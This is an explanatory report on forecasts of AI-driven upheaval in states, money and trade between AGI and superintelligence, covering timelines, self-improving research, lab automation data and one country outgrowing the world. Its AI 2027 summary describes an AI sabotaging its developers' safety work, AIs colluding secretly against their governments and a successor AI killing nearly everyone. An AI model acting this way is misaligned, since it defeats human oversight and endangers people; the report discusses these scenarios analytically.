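# Scenarios of upheaval in states, money and trade between AGI and superintelligence

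## What do these scenarios claim, and what do their terms mean?

Some forecasters, investors and technologists expect AI to upend the balance of power among states, the value of money and the pattern of world trade within a few years. They expect this upheaval to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. They expect much of it to come before superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at such work. In this report, "the window" means the period between the first AGI and the first superintelligence.

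*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026. China follows in 2027, partly through theft, and the US government seizes OpenAI's systems under emergency powers. Societies with such AI make a century of scientific progress in several years, those without it fall behind, and a new cold war begins. On 27 May 2030 the American system takes control of the country's defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese system rates the threat at close to 100% and responds. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, returning humanity to seventeenth-century conditions.

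A scenario describes a sequence of possible events and need not be its author's forecast. Its dates in particular can mislead. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### The shared chain of claims

In most of these predictions, AGI arrives, AI then speeds up AI research, power and wealth shift faster than institutions can respond, and superintelligence follows.

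How fast these scenarios unfold depends on how fast AI research goes. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, people at the leading AI companies believe that an AI as good as a human software engineer might be enough to start one. A company could run a million copies overnight and have a decade's worth of progress by morning, including a better AI that would do the next round of research faster still. This loop could start well before anyone fully automates research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, think it plausible that AI already contributes to the loop by producing training data for its successors.

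*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI that matches human thinking could lead to a "technology explosion", a burst of invention, and then an "industrial explosion", a burst of physical production. Falling computing costs would add to these effects. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a giant company or a government can afford now, even if the best models stopped improving. Parliaments, courts and treaty negotiators take months or years to act, so in these scenarios they respond late.

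Superintelligence could also come from larger models trained on more data, new technical paradigms or better coordination among many AI agents, which *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists alongside self-improvement. Several of these routes could proceed at once.

The predictions themselves fall into three families:

- **States.** One country might outgrow all the others, or its rivals might attack before it can. In Intelligence Rising, a war game that TIME watched in Paris, the American team blocks all chip exports to China about an hour into play, which raises the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Other predictions concern authority at home, where governments might lose their hold on taxes, companies and citizens.
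- **Money.** Interest rates might soar and bonds collapse. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner expects gold to follow them down, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, while Elon Musk expects money itself to stop mattering. A more technical worry is that AI will break the systems that payments rely on.
- **Trade.** Countries that live by selling goods or office work abroad might lose their customers to AI and see their currencies fall, as India does in a 2026 scenario from the firm Citrini Research.

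### Where the window opens and closes

Nearly everyone defines AGI by comparison with human ability, but they disagree about which human and which tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult and adapt the tests that psychologists give people. They score each AI from 0 to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI, so an AI can know more than any professor and still fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies this standard to systems tested in 2024 and 2025. None passes, largely because they stored long-term memories poorly.

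Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as AI that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking, and that human thinking is not all that general. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. TIME sets a higher bar than any of these, requiring an AI to do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person, which is close to what others call superintelligence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser about this shift in the meaning of AGI.

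Claims about when the window opened differ by several years. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Others waited until September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. No generally accepted test for AGI exists, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a test or a definition.

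Astra's results depend heavily on the testing method. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, the model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that even a near-perfect score does not prove that a model is AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark, which would mean the period between AGI and superintelligence has not yet begun.

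The end of the period between AGI and superintelligence is no more clearly defined than its start. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) defines AGI as AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as AI that exceeds any human. These definitions are so close that a small improvement could turn an AGI into a superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Without that limit, the standard would rise as technology improved, and humans with unlimited tools could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one. An AI that equals human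 experts across the board, without surpassing them, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence.

The DeepMind report uses a theoretical measure from two of its authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose and gives simpler tasks more weight. This measure is a continuous scale with no natural thresholds for AGI or superintelligence, so each writer has to choose where to set them.

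*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner gave investors 2028 as the year superintelligence would arrive. With superintelligence in 2028, the window between AGI and superintelligence lasts about five years if AGI came in 2023, and 16 to 27 months if it came in September 2026. Zweibelson uses the two terms interchangeably, which leaves no window. Two people can therefore expect the same events on the same dates and still disagree about whether those events fall inside the window.

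Mathematical models also require this choice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets AGI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80 on an abstract scale of capability, and describes both thresholds as illustrative. Getting from the first to the second takes about 53 years when AI helps only weakly with AI research, and less than half a year when it helps very strongly. A lower threshold for superintelligence would shorten the time in both cases.

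### What states and money rest on

In 1919, the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Soldiers and police uphold the monopoly, and taxes pay for them. Most people pay those taxes and obey most laws without being forced to, because they regard the government as rightful or at least expect everyone else to comply. A government without this voluntary compliance has to spend far more on force and usually collects less tax.

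Rulers who need their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers also have a material reason to seek their consent, bargain with them, and pay for their schools and health care. Carvalho explores a future in which AGI and humanoid robots remove that reason, because output and military strength would no longer depend on a country's population. Many of the predictions about governments and citizens rest on this idea.

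No authority above states has a monopoly on force, so each state relies on its own economy, weapons and allies, and watches how fast its rivals' are growing. A sudden jump in one state's power therefore alarms the others, whatever that state intends.

People use money to make payments, state prices and debts, and store value. A banknote has almost no use of its own, but a shopkeeper accepts it because she expects suppliers and employees to accept it in turn. The state supports that expectation by demanding taxes and enforcing debts in its own currency. If people stop believing that a currency will hold its value, they spend it quickly or switch to another one, and prices rise.

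A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve, issues the currency and steers the interest rate on very short loans. It has less control over long-term rates, which investors set by buying and selling bonds. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a loan at 5% with 3% expected inflation has a real rate of 2%. An ordinary bond promises fixed payments, so its price falls when rates rise. Investors who want a return of 3% a year will pay about $74 for a bond that pays $100 in ten years. If they want 10% instead, they will pay about $39.

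An exchange rate is the price of one currency in terms of another. Foreigners generally need a country's currency to buy its goods, shares or bonds, so the currency's price tends to fall when their demand for these things falls. A country's current account is its exports minus its imports, plus its net income and transfers from abroad. A country with a current account deficit has to cover it by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets.

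### Earlier fiction and prophecy

These claims predate the technology. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Vinge also expected a race to build it. According to TIME, the essay argued that fear would not stop governments, because each advance in automation offered too great an economic and military advantage, and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

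Predictions about the weakening of the state owe more to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London. They explained the size of governments by the costs and rewards of violence. A factory cannot move, so an industrial state could tax it heavily. They predicted that computer networks would let the most productive people earn their living anywhere and keep their wealth in encrypted digital money that governments could not tax. Governments would then have to compete for rich residents as businesses compete for customers, and the welfare state would run out of funds. They expected power to pass to these mobile individuals, whereas in the newer AI scenarios it more often passes to whoever owns the machines.

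Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through an intelligence explosion that also changes money. Manfred Macx, the early hero, gives away business ideas and is supported by the grateful people they enrich. Decades later, the inner solar system runs on "Economics 2.0", a system of exchange among superhuman minds and self-aware corporations. Humans can't take part in it without giving up much of what makes them human, and they end up as refugees.

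The lightest of these precursors is "When the Yogurt Took Over", a 2019 episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* based on a story by John Scalzi. Carvalho retells it at the start of an Oxford economics paper. A laboratory accident produces a superintelligent yogurt, which offers to solve America's problems in return for a hundred-year lease on Ohio and threatens to take its knowledge to China if the government refuses. Later it supplies a plan to clear the national debt within a year and warns that any departure from the instructions will wreck the world economy. The government departs from them anyway, and the yogurt demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue. It had foreseen the government's failure, and it uses its new power to build a space programme and leave the planet. Carvalho prefers to see the yogurt as the human elite that will control AI, though most viewers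 would take it for AI itself, and asks who will control that elite.

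## How long would the period between AGI and superintelligence last?

Forecasts of the period's length range from a few months to several decades. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much faster AI research would go once AI did it. If the period were short, progress would have to come mainly from better software, because new chip factories take years to build. In the extreme case, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, AI keeps improving its own algorithms and training methods on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

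### How research can speed itself up

If a discovery halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many of them on the chips it already owns, all looking for the next discovery. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of work each new discovery takes.

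*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) expresses this condition with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, while the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If r is 2, the next doubling takes about 1.4 times the work with twice the workers, so it takes about 30% less time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the work and therefore twice as long.

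This example applies the same rule to a company whose first doubling takes six months. It assumes that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |
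| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 20 months |

Nobody knows r well. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, a range that includes cases where the explosion fizzles out. They also estimate how much AI would speed up research at the start, how far software is from its limits and how much researchers get in each other's way when many work at once. They put the chance that AI would make at least three years of progress in one year, once it can do all AI research, at about 60%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year at about 20%.

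Experiments could slow this down. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take time and computing power. If half a project's time is spent waiting for results, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. They might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

Estimates of this drag differ widely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a fortyfold gain in staff productivity, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, and it reads a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as implying about eightfold. The same gain in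 staff productivity could therefore mean a modest speed-up or the start of explosive progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, turns this feedback into a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 makes algorithmic research 50% faster. China's government responds by bringing its best researchers together under a company, DeepCent, and gathering new chips at a secure site beside a nuclear power plant. In late 2026 a cheaper version of Agent-1 begins to replace junior programmers, and the American stock market rises 30% over the year.

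In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 triples the speed of research in January 2027. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, the US retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent that achieve little, and both countries move forces into position around Taiwan. In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which writes code better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The copies make research only four times as fast because they still have to wait for experiments.

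OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. By September its new system, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. China is about two months behind. Agent-4 has also developed goals of its own, and OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work so that its successor will serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Someone leaks the evidence to *The New York Times* in October. The story then splits according to whether a committee of company executives and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4.

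In the "race" ending, the US keeps racing because it fears China. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, a superintelligence loyal to Agent-4, before the end of 2027. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the US government, and both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories and weapons. When war seems close, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it. The successor serves neither country, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then colonises space.

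In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read, while the president gives it control of rival American companies' computing power. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in 2028, and this AI obeys the committee. DeepCent's AI doesn't obey China's government and secretly makes a deal with the American AI at that government's expense. The two countries make peace, and around 2030 an AI-assisted coup in China leads to elections. A handful of Americans end up with enormous power over the world.

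In *AI 2027*, about five months pass between OpenBrain's announcement of AGI and the arrival of Agent-5. Kokotajlo and his co-authors already had median estimates for AGI that were later than the story's date, and they then moved them later still. In November 2025 Kokotajlo gave a new date of "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that the group now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s and had set 2034 as its new horizon for superintelligence (*Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

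But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, later judged that AI research in late 2026 was speeding up several months earlier than in the scenario. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) In July 2026, the scenario's authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who blogs as titotal, is the most detailed criticism of the original AI 2027 forecast. One part of the forecast extended a trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of the longest tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long they take people. In some runs of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, for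 example, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The forecast therefore depended little on how capable AI was at the start, and titotal showed that even absurdly short initial horizons gave similar dates. The curve also fitted past progress poorly.

Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, accepted some of these points and revised the model, but still defended the accelerating curve. Lifland argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so if AI ever gets there, the doublings must speed up at some point. This is a fair argument that acceleration will come, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right figure.

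### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the public a way to track the feedback. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at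 least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

So Claude was grading Claude, and even an accurate share of tasks wouldn't measure the speed of research. If all tasks took equal time and the 26% became instantaneous, research would go about 35% faster, assuming nothing else changed. The remaining tasks would soon limit its speed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of tasks involving writing the code that serves models to users. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day, and OpenAI still described humans as central to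 AI development.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capability kept rising at a steady rate. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect was very new or too small to show up in the index.

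The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic let METR study confidential data and interview staff. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research done by AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

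Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research. Outsiders can't check METR's result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

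METR also found that AI models are weak at some research tasks that call for judgement, which matters for how long the speed-up can last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. When the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in this way, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. If AI remains poor at choosing research directions, human judgement will limit the pace however quickly the code gets written.

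Extrapolation gives a much shorter timetable. Mowshowitz cites a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has nearly automated it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the last and hardest tasks will be automated as quickly as the first ones were.

### Could companies slow it down?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in pretraining the company's next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January.

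The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start with better methods.

Amodei also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors, and called for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait would apply to every new model, so the delays would add up. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the longer wait, the estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months.

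Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to project further ahead, to superintelligence (ASI). They found that a 14-day wait delays ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months, less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

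These estimates suggest that a waiting period would delay AGI by more than it would lengthen the time between AGI and superintelligence. A 14-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, a milestone close to AGI, by about 28 days. It would delay superintelligence by 37 days, so the time between the two would grow by about nine days. All these numbers come from one group's model and have wide margins of error. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, and argues that it would probably require an agreement with China, because America's lead is too short for it to slow down for years alone.

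### Faster AI and faster growth

An AI company could reach superintelligence while most of the economy looked much as it had a year earlier. An argument for explosive growth (output growing by about 30% a year or more) therefore has to cover production as well as research.

Companies today can build more machines, but each extra machine adds less output when there are too few workers to run them. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. Suppose a system that does a worker's job costs $100,000 and earns $40,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend all the earnings on more such systems, the AI workforce grows 40% a year as long as each new system earns as much as the last. A larger workforce can also produce more inventions, which raise everyone's output.

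Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) assess this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can substitute for human labour across the economy, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

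Epoch AI, a research group that Besiroglu co-founded, built this logic into an economic model in *GATE* (2025). Under the model's default assumptions, the future gains are large enough to have justified investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That was close to the annual output of the US economy and many times what companies actually spent, so most investors evidently did not share those assumptions.

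Some people expect explosive growth without a software intelligence explosion. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research depends too heavily on experiments and equipment to advance much faster than everything else. They expect AI to transform the economy by doing ordinary work in every industry, which would mean a longer period between AGI and superintelligence, with more economic change during it.

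Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, reject both kinds of explosion. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, each of which can only go so fast. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The big improvements came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and production lines to suit electricity and retrained their workers. In medicine and other areas where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements to slow adoption further, and think it right that they do.

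In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and to come out of it so capable that present judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter. A superintelligence might design a factory around itself instead of waiting for managers to learn how to use it. But it would still need permits, electricity, machinery and data about how the factory really runs. Greater intelligence should shorten the delays in getting these, though no one has shown by how much.

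Economic growth so far has been ordinary. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Nearly all of this comes from spending on AI and from shareholders spending more because they feel richer. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

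These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because AI's abilities have improved enormously in a few years while output has barely changed. They are weaker evidence about an economy in which AI can do almost every job. As long as people are needed for some part of most work, that part limits the gain from automating the rest. Faster growth as AI took over more jobs entirely would be better evidence for Erdil and Besiroglu's view.

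### What fits into a short window

Even explosive growth takes time to add up. If output began to grow at 30% a year on the day AGI arrived, it would be only about 12% higher after five months, the gap between AGI and superintelligence in *AI 2027*. It would be about 80% higher after 27 months, the longest possible gap if AGI arrived in September 2026 and superintelligence arrived in 2028, Aschenbrenner's date for it. Both figures are on the high side, because growth would take time to reach 30%.

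Physical and legal change is slower still. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax in October 2021, and the first of them applied it in 2024. Neither project would have fit within a two-year period between AGI and superintelligence. Robots could shorten construction, but building them would also take time.

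Expectations can change much sooner. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period, before the policy had changed any product. An investor who becomes convinced that AI will transform the economy in three years has a reason to buy or sell today. Militaries can also act early. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese forces move towards Taiwan five months before OpenBrain announces AGI.

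Some of the predicted upheavals in states, money and trade could therefore happen in a shorter period than others. A fall in bond prices requires only that enough investors believe superintelligence is near, and an attack on a data centre requires only that a few leaders believe it. Either could happen before AGI, even if the belief were wrong. A country would lose an export industry or a tax base more slowly, because customers must change suppliers and companies must replace workers. Much of that could happen before superintelligence if the period after AGI lasted ten years, but most of it would come afterwards if the period lasted five months. Forecasts based on how people and governments have behaved in the past would be least reliable after superintelligence.

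## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that led in AI might come to dominate the others without fighting them, by growing until their economies were tiny compared with its own. Tom Davidson examines this idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Weapons are the obvious way to get one, but economic growth might also be enough. Rivals might still use force to stop the leading country, a possibility that Davidson sets aside.

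### Why the larger economy might pull away

Economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. The US economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both double every 30 years, the US economy will still be about eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could keep reinvesting its output in AI workers and robots. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy expanded. A simple formula for this kind of growth is

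Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. At any moment the growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Here are two economies with starting sizes of 2 and 1, when k is 0.01:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
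|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 51 |

In year 50 the larger economy becomes infinite, so the formula can't describe a real economy for long. It has the same flaw that titotal found in the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

Davidson also gives a version that doesn't need infinite growth. Suppose two countries go through the same stages of growth, and one is 50% larger. At 3% growth, the smaller country is about 14 years behind, and it stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up. Once the leader's economy doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. This requires growth of about 40% a year, which most economists do not expect. It also requires that the smaller country not catch up by learning from the larger one.

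### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade grow together, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could still trade among themselves, and their bloc, three times as large, would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the leading country in AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The US now produces one dollar for every three that other countries produce. If that rose to eight for every three, the US would produce over 70% of the total, and the same multiplication would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and lowered other countries' combined share only from 99% to 92%, a change small enough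 to go largely unnoticed. A US rise from 25% to over 70% would cut their combined share by more than half.

Even with explosive growth, one country would take years to outgrow the rest of the world. If the US economy grew 30% a year and every other economy grew 3%, the US would reach half of world output in a little under five years and 99% in about 25. If superintelligence came within two years of AGI, most of this divergence would happen after it arrived.

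A bloc of countries could start sooner. Davidson's rough figures for the US, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5% of world output. Without Australia, the total would fall to 49%, just short of a majority.

No country makes everything its growth depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a US cut off from it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A US that produced more than half of world output before would still do so afterwards. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, compared with almost 50 years at today's growth rate. The US might also avoid a sudden break, either by using the threat of one to win better terms or by withdrawing from trade gradually.

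The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every country loses the same fraction of its production. Suppose the US has 55% of world output and loses two-thirds of its production, while the other countries lose only half of theirs. The US share then falls to 45%, and the other countries are in a position to pull away.

### Copying, precedent and space

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Other countries can adopt discoveries that the leading country had to make for itself, which is partly how Japan and China grew so much faster than the US for decades. AI spreads in the same way. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how the model's performance rose with computing time, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A company that sells access to its AI also gives rivals a chance to train their own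 models on its answers, and a customer who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

Companies in the leading country would also have good reasons to help foreigners. AGI would make mental work cheap, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the US. An American AI company could earn a great deal by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German factory might keep most of the profit.

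For the US to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many such sales. This would make the country poorer at first in return for a larger share of future output, and its AI companies would object. Davidson sees two ways it could happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and economy. More plausibly, the US and its allies might extend their controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

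Members of such a bloc could later be outgrown by a smaller bloc within it. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this would stop a bloc from forming, because a shared ideology such as democracy could hold it together, and a single country has a government that can keep its regions from breaking away. The first reason seems weaker, since allies that share an ideology often quarrel about trade.

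An economic lead might also be temporary. If technology eventually reaches its limits, the leader will stop growing and the others will catch up. Davidson answers that the leader could claim resources in space before that happens. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources could keep its share for good, even after everyone had the same technology. But it would raise its share this way only if the first to arrive could take more than their share of world output, and Davidson leaves open whether they could.

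### A small country or a single company

Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overrates how much rivals could gain by copying the leader. He argued in a public exchange with Davidson that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader made progress 100 times faster than normal, a rival's engineers would still need months to understand a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets. At 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo concluded that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with such a lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

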